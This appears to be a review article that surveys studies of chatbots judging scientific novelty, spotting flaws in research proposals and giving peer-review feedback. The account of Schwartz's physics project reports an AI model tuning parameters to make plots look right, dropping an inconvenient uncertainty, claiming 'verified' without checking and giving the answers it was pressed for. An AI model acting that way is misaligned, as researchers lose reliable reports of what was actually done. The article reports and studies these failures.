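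It isn't clear whether these habits are changing science as a whole. Bao and colleagues examined almost 39 million medicine and social science papers published from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that mentioned no null result had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release. The researchers couldn't tell which authors had used a chatbot or at what stage, so the rise may have other causes. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers which found that AI tools made individual scientists more productive but narrowed the range of topics they studied collectively.

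### Asking a chatbot whether an idea is new

Bao and colleagues also gave three models the scientists' rating instructions. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any of the four questions. A correlation of 0.35 means one set of ratings accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. The scientists gave weak ideas harsh scores, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the spread of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

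The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. The average novelty scores were 6.67 and 4.36 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 7.30 and 6.20 from DeepSeek R1. The scientists rated only the AI hypotheses, so the survey can't show directly that the models' ranking was wrong.

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) reconstructed the research questions behind 746 computer science papers. They gave six models the earlier work those papers had built on, and each model wrote five questions of its own. On 50 examples, two experts and two LLM judges compared the paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five and decided which was less obvious. The experts didn't know which question was the model's.

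| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the author's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Both experts preferred the author's question overall, even though GPT-5.5 had five attempts and the author had one. They said many of GPT-5.5's questions sounded as if they filled a gap in the literature but were small variations on a single background paper. Similarly, an assistant's suggestion to test the author's effect in one more age group would be a minor idea even if nobody had done it.

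The LLM judges could recognise this weakness when the researchers asked about it specifically. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated, from 0 to 3, how closely each question was tied to one source. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, and the models' questions averaged between 1.00 and 1.55, even though the researchers counted only each model's best score. It may therefore be better to ask an assistant "Is this just a small change to one existing paper?" than "Is this novel?"

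Other tests use peer reviewers' judgments as the correct answers. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built the RINoBench benchmark from papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers had scored each paper's novelty. Schopf and Färber kept the papers on which reviewers roughly agreed, converted each into a short description of its idea, and placed the average score on a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A model is given the description and a list of related work, and must produce a score and a justification.

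*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six models on this benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The main measure was macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each of the five scores, then averages the results so that rare scores count as much as common ones. The best model got 17.1 out of 100. Picking scores at random would get about 18.5, given how the scores are distributed among the 277 test ideas.

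The models' novelty scores were off by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, which is better than random scores (about 1.4) but about the same as giving every idea a 3 (0.86). The models came close to doing that, since they mostly answered 3 or 4 and almost never correctly identified the least or most novel ideas. When an assistant tells an author that an idea is "moderately novel, with some new elements," it is probably giving its usual answer.

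The justifications were much better than the scores. Depending on the model, they covered about 65–80% of the reviewers' points about what was already known. A model might correctly write that a method already exists and only its application is new, then give the same middling score it gives to most ideas. That comment is more useful to the author than the score because she can check it against the earlier paper.

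Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NovBench*, tested something closer to an ordinary conversation. The models read only the novelty claims from the introductions of 1,684 papers and wrote assessments, which the researchers compared with the reviewers' comments. They conclude that current models have a limited understanding of scientific novelty. An author who pastes her summary into a chatbot gives it much the same material, in which she has already decided what counts as new.

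### Changes in the wording of the question

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, made the task easier and varied how they posed it. They took top-rated ICLR 2026 submissions whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed, and bottom-rated submissions whose originality most had disputed and none had praised. They added ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated when given only the name of a research area. Six models then judged the ideas singly or in pairs.

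With single ideas written by people, macro-F1 ranged from 60.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 80.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. If a judge is right about 80% of the time for new and old ideas alike, a verdict of "novel" has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the chance that an idea is new from 10% to 31%. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and the chance rises only to 14%. Both estimates are optimistic for an author, because her idea probably lies between the extremes that Sternlicht and colleagues chose.

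The verdicts also depended heavily on the prompt. In one version, the researchers told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. In another, they just asked which idea was novel. On pairs with a generated idea, leaving out the reviewers reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and changed 55.8% of its verdicts. Ties counted as wrong, so some of the changed verdicts may have been ties rather than reversals.

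Testing a judge on human papers would not have revealed this weakness. On pairs of human-written ideas, GPT-5.4 lost only about 7 points from the same change, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 21. So a prompt that works well for one model and one kind of idea may work badly for others. The author can at least ask the same question in several ways. If the answer changes, she shouldn't rely on any version.

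### Attempts to improve the verdicts

More reasoning and more information did not reliably improve the models' judgments of novelty. In Sternlicht and colleagues' study, reducing the models' reasoning effort lowered their scores by at most 7 points and sometimes raised them. Adding summaries of five related papers raised some models' scores by up to 16 points but left others unchanged. Two systems built to assess novelty by searching the literature first did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

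Related papers can mislead a judge of novelty in both directions. One model correctly recognised a combination of two concepts as new, then dismissed it after seeing a separate paper on each concept. In another case, a model correctly called an idea a broad combination of known parts, but reversed that judgement when none of the papers it was shown contained the whole combination. A literature search can still serve as a check, depending on who interprets the results.

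One instruction in the standard prompt, not to give credit for trivial or incremental contributions, did seem useful for judging AI-generated ideas. Without it, every judge did worse at comparing human ideas with generated ones, while comparisons between human ideas changed little.

Schopf and colleagues predicted reviewers' scores from the numbers a model uses internally to represent an idea, instead of using the score the model gives in its output. They took these numbers at the end of the model's reasoning and passed them to a simple statistical classifier trained on 1,104 reviewed ideas. The model then wrote a justification to fit the predicted score. Across nine open models, this gave a macro-F1 of 20.0 to 25.2, on average 22% higher than the best alternative method for each model.

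These scores are still low, since random choices would get about 18.5. Schopf and colleagues argue that the models' internal numbers already contain better judgements than their answers show. But the classifier was trained on more than a thousand examples of reviewers' scores, so some of the judgement may come from them. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which users of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini don't have.

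Bao and colleagues got better results by training a fairly small open model on the scientists' own ratings. Shown two hypotheses rated by the same scientist, the biology version picked the one rated more novel 69% of the time, and the social science version did so 64% of the time. General chatbots that compared two hypotheses directly were right 53–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained model learned what scientists currently consider novel, so it could undervalue ideas they don't yet appreciate.

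### When experts disagree

Experts also disagree with each other, so it may be unfair to blame a chatbot for disagreeing with them. Schopf and Färber started with 6,410 papers and dropped nearly half because the reviewers' novelty scores were too far apart. Bao and colleagues calculated that two reviewers ranking the same two conference papers agree only 61% of the time. The two experts who compared research questions agreed in 60% of cases, but given how often each preferred the author's question, they would have agreed in about 49% by chance.

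Experts' overall preferences vary too. Reviewers in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues favoured AI ideas, but the experts who judged GPT-5.5's questions did not. In a study by Sternlicht and colleagues, a computer science professor compared 30 generated ideas with ideas from highly rated papers and preferred the human idea every time. However, Si and colleagues compared AI ideas with ones that experts had written for the experiment, a much lower standard than the best papers at a major conference.

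Disagreement among reviewers limits how well any judge can predict their choices. Suppose that one paper in each pair is better, and that every reviewer independently has the same chance of choosing it. Reviewers who agree 61% of the time are then right about 73% of the time, because 0.73² + 0.27² is about 0.61. A perfect judge would therefore match a single reviewer in only about 73% of cases. By this rough standard, the trained model's 69% is close to the limit and the chatbots' 53–61% is well below it, although the trained model predicted different ratings from those used to measure the reviewers' agreement.

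Random disagreement among experts also can't explain the chatbots' other problems. The models did poorly on RINoBench even though it includes only papers whose reviewers roughly agreed. If an LLM judge rates one of two ideas as more novel under one prompt but reverses its choice under another, at least one verdict must be wrong, whatever the experts think. Random disagreement also wouldn't make LLM judges favour AI questions.

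An author can reduce errors by asking more experts. If each expert is right 73% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 82% of the time. Asking one chatbot the same question repeatedly seems to help less. When Sternlicht and colleagues used one answer about each idea instead of a majority vote of three, the judges' scores changed by less than 5 points, and nearly half of the scores went up.

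## Can chatbots find the flaws in a research plan?

A new idea still needs an experiment that can test it. Suppose the researcher who suspects that clock changes lower test scores plans to compare students' scores in the weeks before and after the change. If teachers set harder tests later in the term, scores could fall even if students lost no sleep. An assistant should find it easier to spot this flaw than to judge whether an idea is new, because the plan contains most of the information it needs.

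Some researchers test models by asking them to judge a whole research plan. Others plant errors in a text and count how many the models find. Authors usually want a model to list a plan's problems and judge whether the plan will work, but models are much better at listing the problems.

### Verdicts on whole proposals

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, asked 12 models to judge 1,099 research proposals in machine learning. The proposals come from papers submitted to ICLR, the conference that also supplied the ideas for the RINoBench novelty test. The researchers built the set in four steps:

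1. From 35,209 submissions between 2022 and 2026, they kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores for soundness.
2. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 out of 4, and flawed if it was 2 or lower. They dropped the papers in between.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, staying close to the original wording and leaving out the results.
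4. Other models split each extract into separate claims and looked for support in the paper. The researchers kept an extract if at least 70% of its claims had support.

This left 641 sound proposals and 458 flawed ones. The standard prompt told each model to act as an expert reviewer, explain its reasoning step by step and rate the proposal's rigour as high or low. On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the flawed ones.

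An approval under this prompt has a likelihood ratio of about 1.24 (0.918 ÷ 0.740), and a rejection has a ratio of about 0.32 (0.082 ÷ 0.260). If 200 out of 1,000 plans are sound, the average model would approve about 184 of the sound plans and 592 of the 800 flawed ones, so an approval raises the chance that a plan is sound from 20% to only about 24%. The model would reject about 16 sound plans and 208 flawed ones, so a rejection lowers the chance to about 7%. A rejection is more informative because the models seldom reject a sound plan.

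### Asking for severity

Ho and colleagues also tried a severe prompt, which told the models to rate rigour as low unless the proposal gave clear evidence of it. False approvals fell to 19.9%, but the models now recognised only 36.2% of the sound proposals. The last two columns below show how each verdict would change the probability that a plan is sound, starting from 20%.

| Model and prompt | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Chance after approval | Chance after rejection |
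|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 24% | 7% |
| Average of 12, severe | 36.2% | 19.9% | 31% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, severe | 66.4% | 27.8% | 37% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 35% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4, severe | 0.0% | 0.0% | no approvals | 20% |

On average, the severe prompt mainly made the models less lenient. The gap between their approval rates for sound and flawed proposals was 17.8 percentage points under the standard prompt and 16.3 under the severe one. Approval became somewhat stronger evidence that a proposal was sound, while rejection became much weaker evidence that it was flawed. An author who assumes that harsh feedback must be honest might abandon a plan whose chance of being sound has fallen only from 20% to 17%.

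The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score under the standard prompt but rejected every proposal under the severe one, so its verdict no longer helped to tell sound proposals from flawed ones. The severe prompt raised Claude Opus 4.6's macro-F1 score from 60.2 to 69.1. Opus rejected so few sound proposals under the standard prompt that a rejection was strong evidence of a flaw, but this was no longer the case under the severe prompt, where an approval became more informative instead.

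### Why flawed proposals pass

Flattery of an author can't explain these false approvals, because the prompts didn't say who had written the proposal or what anyone thought of it. Training on human preferences doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Ho and colleagues found that the base version of an open Qwen3.5 model rejected 19.0% of flawed proposals, and the version fine-tuned to follow instructions rejected 19.2%. Larger models in the family weren't consistently stricter. An author who describes a flawed plan neutrally in a new session may therefore still get it approved.

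The models do react to glaring flaws. The researchers took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field, so the experiments no longer tested the hypotheses. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the altered versions. The flaws in real proposals are usually subtler.

Sometimes a model mentions a serious flaw and approves the plan anyway. One proposal described a speech system that was supposed to need less computing power than a full audio-visual one, but listed no measure of computing use. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission and still rated the rigour high. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that computing use might be implicitly covered. Ho and colleagues suspect that the models give too much weight to familiar datasets and standard comparisons in their overall judgement. They present only a few such cases, so it's unclear how common the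 problem is, but an author who reads the verdict and skims the comments could miss a serious flaw.

A literature search made little difference. Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval, a system that retrieves earlier papers and scores a proposal's methods from 0 to 10. With a pass mark of 7, it approved nearly everything. With a pass mark of 8, among proposals for which it found enough literature, it approved 73.3% of the sound ones and 66.0% of the flawed ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

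### Two versions of the same experiment

Whole proposals differ in many ways, so it's hard to know what a model responded to. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, avoided this problem by comparing plans that differ in one detail. They took experiments from 981 papers that leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or special mention, and a language model wrote a second version of each plan with one methodological flaw. A typical plan has about 1,050 words, and a typical edit changes 2% of the text. In a practice example for the human checkers, the altered version tuned a model's settings on the test data, which would inflate its accuracy.

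The researchers filtered out pairs in which the edit made no real difference or was easy to recognise as an edit. They also removed pairs that were easy for some models, which left 1,858. For each pair, a model had to pick the sounder design twice, with the order reversed the second time. It got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would earn credit 25% of the time.

The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, got 78–79% of the pairs right in both orders. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs, and its score uses Opus 5's answers for those. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual comparisons but got only 43% of pairs right in both orders.

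Most models that chose correctly in only one order usually did so when they saw the sound design first. These correct choices were rarely luck. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its reasoning in that order correctly explained the planted flaw 92% of the time, yet it chose the flawed design when the order was reversed.

Ebadian and colleagues read the reasoning behind wrong choices and found several patterns. Models often mistook specific detail for rigour. In one case, a model noted that a design leaked information it shouldn't, but preferred it because the plan disclosed the leak, while the sound design left the procedure unspecified. Models also excused flaws as standard practice in the field or repeated the flawed plan's own justification. One model called the exclusion of failed runs a red flag when the plans were presented in one order and a perfect solution when the order was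 reversed.

These habits could be a problem when someone repeatedly revises a plan in response to an assistant's critiques. Revision tends to make a plan more detailed, more conventional and better defended, so the assistant may rate it more highly even if the flaw remains. This is an inference, because the study didn't follow plans through revisions.

More specific questions helped. On 896 of the harder pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the prompt said that one design was flawed, and better still when it named the type of flaw. An author doesn't know which flaw her plan has, but she can ask about the common types in turn:

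- Does anything else change along with the factor she is testing?
- Does her measure match her claim?
- Does one side of the comparison have an unfair advantage?
- Does the method use information it shouldn't have?

In the experiment, however, every pair contained a flaw. If her plan is sound, asking an assistant to find a particular flaw might produce a false alarm.

An author also rarely has a corrected version of her plan to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues therefore had models score each design on its own, from 0 to 100. Opus 5 did best, but it gave the sound version a higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did 4 to 19 points worse than when it compared the two designs directly.

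### Errors planted in papers

Lists of specific problems are more useful, since the author can check each item. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy to find, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how one paper's main outcome was calculated. General models and two commercial review tools then reviewed the papers.

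The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times did not reveal any more errors.

A system that finds 71% of errors will often miss at least one in a plan. If a plan has five errors and the system has an independent 71% chance of finding each, it will find all five only 18% of the time. So an author who fixes every error the system lists still has good reason to expect more.

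*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for papers from eight fields, including economics, genomics and physics. The best system used GPT-5.5 to review each paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the rest. It found 71.6% of the planted errors. It did best on flaws in experimental design and analysis, where it found 85.2%, and worst on small changes to formulas and numbers, where it found 47.3%. When asked in a single prompt for every problem in the paper, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors.

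The choice of model can matter more than the instructions it is given. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. When asked in one sentence for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With 978 lines of instructions instead, Opus found 53.3% and Gemini 37.3%, but GPT-5.5 only 61.3%. If a chatbot finds few problems in an author's work, the reason may just be a weak model or a vague prompt.

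An earlier test produced much lower scores. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues had models produce 713 altered versions of machine-learning papers, each with an inserted error that undermined a central claim. GPT-5 did best, but found only 39.1% of the errors with ten guesses per paper. Xi and colleagues had discarded every error that the model that inserted it could find again, so their test contains only errors that at least one strong model had already missed. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that detection almost doubled within a year.

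### Missing information

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (recording a study's plan publicly before collecting data) and about whether the authors had reported all their measures. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

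A study of grant proposals found a similar weakness. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, took six real applications to a British research funder and created versions with 42 kinds of flaws, such as an inflated budget or a missing team member. The LLM-based reviewing systems detected only 21.2% of the flaws. They almost never detected problems with clarity, and never detected missing explanations of abbreviations.

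Thorne and colleagues think that models fill such gaps from context instead of questioning them. That would also help explain why models have trouble spotting omissions, though people do too, because nothing in the text looks wrong. If an author's plan doesn't say how difficult the tests are, a chatbot may discuss the rest of the plan helpfully without mentioning the omission.

The overall rate in the grant study is weak evidence about leading assistants, because the proposals were confidential and the researchers therefore used open models that could run on a single local graphics processor. Their comparison of methods may be more widely relevant. Reviewing one group of sections at a time gave an average detection score of 0.29 out of 1, and reviewing the whole proposal at once gave 0.17. A "council" of five personas, including a methodological sceptic and a cost analyst, also scored 0.17.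 Together with Nguyen and colleagues' result, this suggests that an author may gain more by submitting her plan in parts than by asking the assistant to play several reviewers.

### False alarms

A reviewer that objects to everything would find every flaw, so detection rates mean little without a count of false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors in the ten papers, but it made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Some of the comments that didn't match those errors may have identified real problems in the original papers, but nobody checked.

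Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by having the systems review clean copies of the papers. A language model picked out the definite criticisms from each review and ignored tentative ones. The researchers checked these criticisms using code, algebra software or panels of other models. For most systems, the false-positive rate was below 10%. This is encouraging, but the test covered errors with a specific location in the text, such as wrong numbers, misquoted sources and contradictions. Broader objections to a design, which are harder to check, may be wrong more often.

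Users of a public website run by Nguyen and colleagues liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. A language model attributed 38.5% of the dislikes to false alarms and another 17.3% to trivial points. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these figures may not represent the rest.

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on conference papers, GPT-5.5 made an average of about 16 comments on strong papers and 22 on weak ones. The weaker paper in a pair got more comments 83% of the time, so the number of comments is some guide to quality. But an author with only one plan has nothing to compare it with, and could easily take 16 comments as a sign that a strong plan is bad.

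### The quality of the labels

Models' poor scores could also mean that the labels were wrong. This objection applies to SoundnessBench because the ICLR reviewers had read full papers, including results the models never saw. Reviewers may have rated a paper low for careless execution even though its plan was good.

To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and planned experiments alone. Under the standard prompt, the average false approval rate on these proposals was 64.8% using the experts' labels and 65.3% using the reviewers' labels. It was 63.3% where the experts and reviewers agreed, so wrong labels can't account for most of the false approvals.

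The published figures also allow a rough comparison between the experts and the models. They imply that the experts agreed with the reviewers on about 260 of the 327 proposals. The experts approved 69 of the 119 proposals that reviewers had rated sound and 17 of the 208 rated flawed, so they were about 7 times as likely to approve a proposal rated sound as one rated flawed. For the average model, given the same proposals and the standard prompt, the ratio was 1.3, and no model exceeded about 3.4 under either prompt. If a proposal had a 20% chance of being sound, an expert's approval would raise that chance to about 64%.

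This comparison treats the reviewers' labels as correct, and Ho and colleagues don't offer it as a measure of human ability. Experts and reviewers in the same field may also share mistaken ideas about what makes a good plan. Still, the comparison suggests that the proposals contain evidence about their soundness that the models' verdicts don't reflect.

The labels in Tampered ML are not fully reliable. From human checks of 210 pairs, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark's pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. Before the checkers learned which design had been altered, they preferred the original in 59% of pairs and the altered version in 35%, and were unsure about the rest. The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had got wrong, so these preference figures don't measure how well people would do on the benchmark. When checkers rejected a pair,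 they often considered the supposed flaw a legitimate alternative. Some of Opus 5's errors may therefore be defensible choices.

With planted errors, it's usually clearer that something is wrong. Human checkers judged at least 90% of the sampled errors in FLAWS to be valid, and 33 of 40 in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark. But planted errors may not resemble the ones researchers make. Language models wrote many of them, and may tend to write errors that other models easily notice. In SoundnessBench, GPT-5.4 approved 1% of the proposals with planted mismatches but 35.4% of those that reviewers had found flawed, which suggests that the difference between planted and real errors can be large.

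### Newer models

Even the newest models in SoundnessBench, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the best available. In Tampered ML, Opus 4.6 got 43% of pairs right in both orders, while Opus 5 got 77.9%. Part of this increase could come from how Ebadian and colleagues removed easy pairs. If they used older models to decide which pairs were easy, they would have removed some pairs those models got right, making the models look worse than they are. More reasoning time improved each model's score, but Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most other models at their best.

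Newer models don't do better on every test. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 errors with high reasoning effort, compared with 56 for GPT-5.4 at the same setting. But Claude Opus 4.8 found 52, fewer than the 59 for Opus 4.6, although Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors.

The improvement also looks smaller when models score one design at a time. Opus 4.6's score fell the least of any model's under this condition, which puts it at roughly 62%, compared with 68.8% for Opus 5. Most of Opus 5's advantage over Opus 4.6 therefore appears when it can compare the flawed design with a sound version, which an author asking about her only plan doesn't have.

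## Does acting on a chatbot's criticism improve the work?

A critic that misses some flaws can still improve a plan, because the author can fix the ones it finds. Suppose an assistant tells the researcher that tests may get harder later in the term. She can add schools in a region that doesn't change its clocks for comparison, which improves her plan even if the assistant's approval is unreliable. Many authors report such improvements.

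### Authors who used the comments

In an early survey, 308 researchers from 110 institutions received GPT-4's comments on their own papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) recount in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* that 57.4% found the comments helpful, and 82.4% found them more useful than those of at least some human reviewers. Liang's dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2026), which includes the survey, reports that 65.3% said the comments raised points humans had overlooked.

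Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into parts, has a reasoning model check each one, and combines the results. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used it before submitting papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. The tool reviewed each paper once. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35.4% said it had found gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% said they had run new experiments because of it. One STOC author, Vijay Vazirani, credited it with finding "a subtle though fatal bug" in his algorithm.

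The tool reviewed over 4,700 papers, but only 857 people answered the surveys, and they may have been more satisfied than those who didn't. Over 90% found the comments helpful, yet only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML considered them mostly or entirely factual. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% of the STOC respondents found the comments helpful without considering them mostly factual. Presumably these respondents could tell which comments to ignore.

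AAAI, another AI conference, added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5,834 survey responses from authors and reviewers, who knew which reviews came from AI. Respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones, on a five-point scale, for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors themselves (by 0.22). Among authors, 34.4% agreed that the AI had raised important points that the human reviewers had left out, and 37.6% disagreed. That is much less favourable than the early survey's 65.3%, although the questions weren't identical.

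An author's decision to act on a comment is better evidence of its value than a survey answer. Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *GOODPOINT*, collected the reviews of about 19,000 ICLR papers and the authors' replies. They counted a comment as successful if the author accepted it as valid and promised a change, now or in future work. A model trained on these replies predicted that 45.8% of GPT-5.2's comments would succeed. But the ICLR authors were replying to reviewers who would help decide whether to accept their papers, so they had a reason to agree with comments they privately rejected. Only 13% of GPT-5.2's comments matched a successful point that several human reviewers had made, and the rest could be new insights or trivia.

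Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, ran a randomised trial with 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. In 2024, they emailed AI comments to authors for half the papers and sent nothing for the rest. Over the next month, the control group posted about four revisions per 100 papers. The comments increased that rate by 12.55%, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. Some authors probably never opened the comments, so the effect on those who read them may have been larger. Others may have revised only because the email reminded them of their paper. The trial counted revisions but did not assess whether they improved the papers.

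A trial by Thakkar and colleagues did measure quality, but of peer reviews rather than papers. At ICLR 2025, they randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews to receive AI feedback, which mostly asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers then compared 100 pairs of original and updated reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. The pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the average benefit was smaller. Still, this blind comparison is stronger evidence of improvement than a higher revision rate.

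### Two experts' accounts

In *The QMA Singularity*, a September 2025 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how GPT-5 contributed a key step to a proof. He and Freek Witteveen had a matrix that changed with a parameter. They needed to show that its largest eigenvalue (a number that measures how strongly a matrix can stretch a vector) couldn't start near 0 and then stay extremely close to 1 for long. GPT-5's first answer was confident and plausible, but Aaronson recognized that it was wrong and explained why.

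After a few more rounds, within half an hour, GPT-5 suggested studying the sum of 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. This sum becomes enormous when any eigenvalue approaches 1, and it is simple enough to analyse. Aaronson and Witteveen checked without AI that it worked. Aaronson thinks they would have solved the problem themselves in a week or two. Commenters pointed out that similar formulas were already well known, and one proposed an alternative that Aaronson thought was better. GPT-5's suggestion still saved the two experts time, and they were able to check it themselves.

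*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a much longer project. Over two weeks, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the debris from particle collisions. He gave only written instructions and never edited a file. The resulting paper took 110 drafts and 50–60 hours of his time. He considers it a valuable contribution to his field and estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone.

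Schwartz spent many of those hours catching errors. After three days, Claude produced a professional-looking draft whose plots matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely, he found Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. Later, when he asked for a plot with a standard uncertainty band, Claude smoothed the curve and left out one source of uncertainty because it looked too large. The correct plot in the final paper looks similar, so Schwartz couldn't have recognised the problem from the picture alone.

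The most serious error was in the formula the whole paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz also missed this at first and needed hours to confirm it, but Claude could repair the formula once he told it what was wrong. Claude also wrote "verified" when it hadn't checked anything, and under repeated pressure it gave the answer he seemed to want. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught some errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

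At one point in the project, Claude found no more mistakes when Schwartz asked it to double-check, although serious ones remained. An author who couldn't do the physics might have stopped there.

### Pleasing the critic without flattery

Revising until a critic is satisfied can mislead an author even if the critic never flatters her. Suppose that an assistant gives each version of a plan a score made up of two parts:

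score = quality + judge's error

The judge might score a version too high because it uses a familiar method, or too low because it uses an unusual term, but these errors average zero.

The researcher asks for ten versions of her plan and keeps the one with the highest score. Quality varies between versions with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1 point, and the error varies independently with a standard deviation of 2. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. If they follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 3.4 points. Only part of this gain is real:

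gain in quality = gain in score × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + error variance)

A variance is a squared standard deviation, so real differences in quality account for 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or one fifth, of the variance in scores. The chosen version is about 0.7 points better than average, and the rest of its advantage in score is error. If she chose from a hundred versions, the score would rise by 5.6 points and quality by 1.1. A longer search produces a better plan, but also a bigger gap between how good the plan looks and how good it is. Making the judge more lenient or stricter towards every version by the same amount wouldn't change which one she keeps.

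The loop still helps in this example, but it does harm when a change that raises the judge's score makes the plan worse. Suppose the plan admits that harder tests could explain part of the drop in scores, and the assistant calls this passage hesitant. Deleting it lowers the plan's quality by 1 point but raises the judge's error by 2, so the judge's score rises by 1. The researcher deletes an accurate warning and believes she has improved the plan.

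A higher score from the chatbot is less likely to be misleading in early rounds, when a draft often has obvious flaws and fixing them raises both quality and score. Once the author has fixed the flaws that the chatbot can detect, more of the changes that still raise the score will do so because the chatbot misjudges them.

A second judge can reveal the problem if its errors differ from the first judge's. If the two judges' errors are independent, the second judge should score the chosen version only 0.7 points above average, which is the real gain. But if the second judge's errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, it will score that version about 2.1 points above average, three times the real gain.

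*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers using comments from an AI reviewer. It reports that the reviewer's scores averaged 5.37 for the original human-written papers and 6.53 for the best revision of each. A second AI reviewer's scores also rose, which the paper takes as evidence of real improvement. *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform with AI reviewers, also treats higher AI scores on resubmitted papers as a sign of better quality. But if scores fluctuate, choosing each paper's best revision by its score guarantees some apparent gain, and a second AI reviewer may share the first one's errors.

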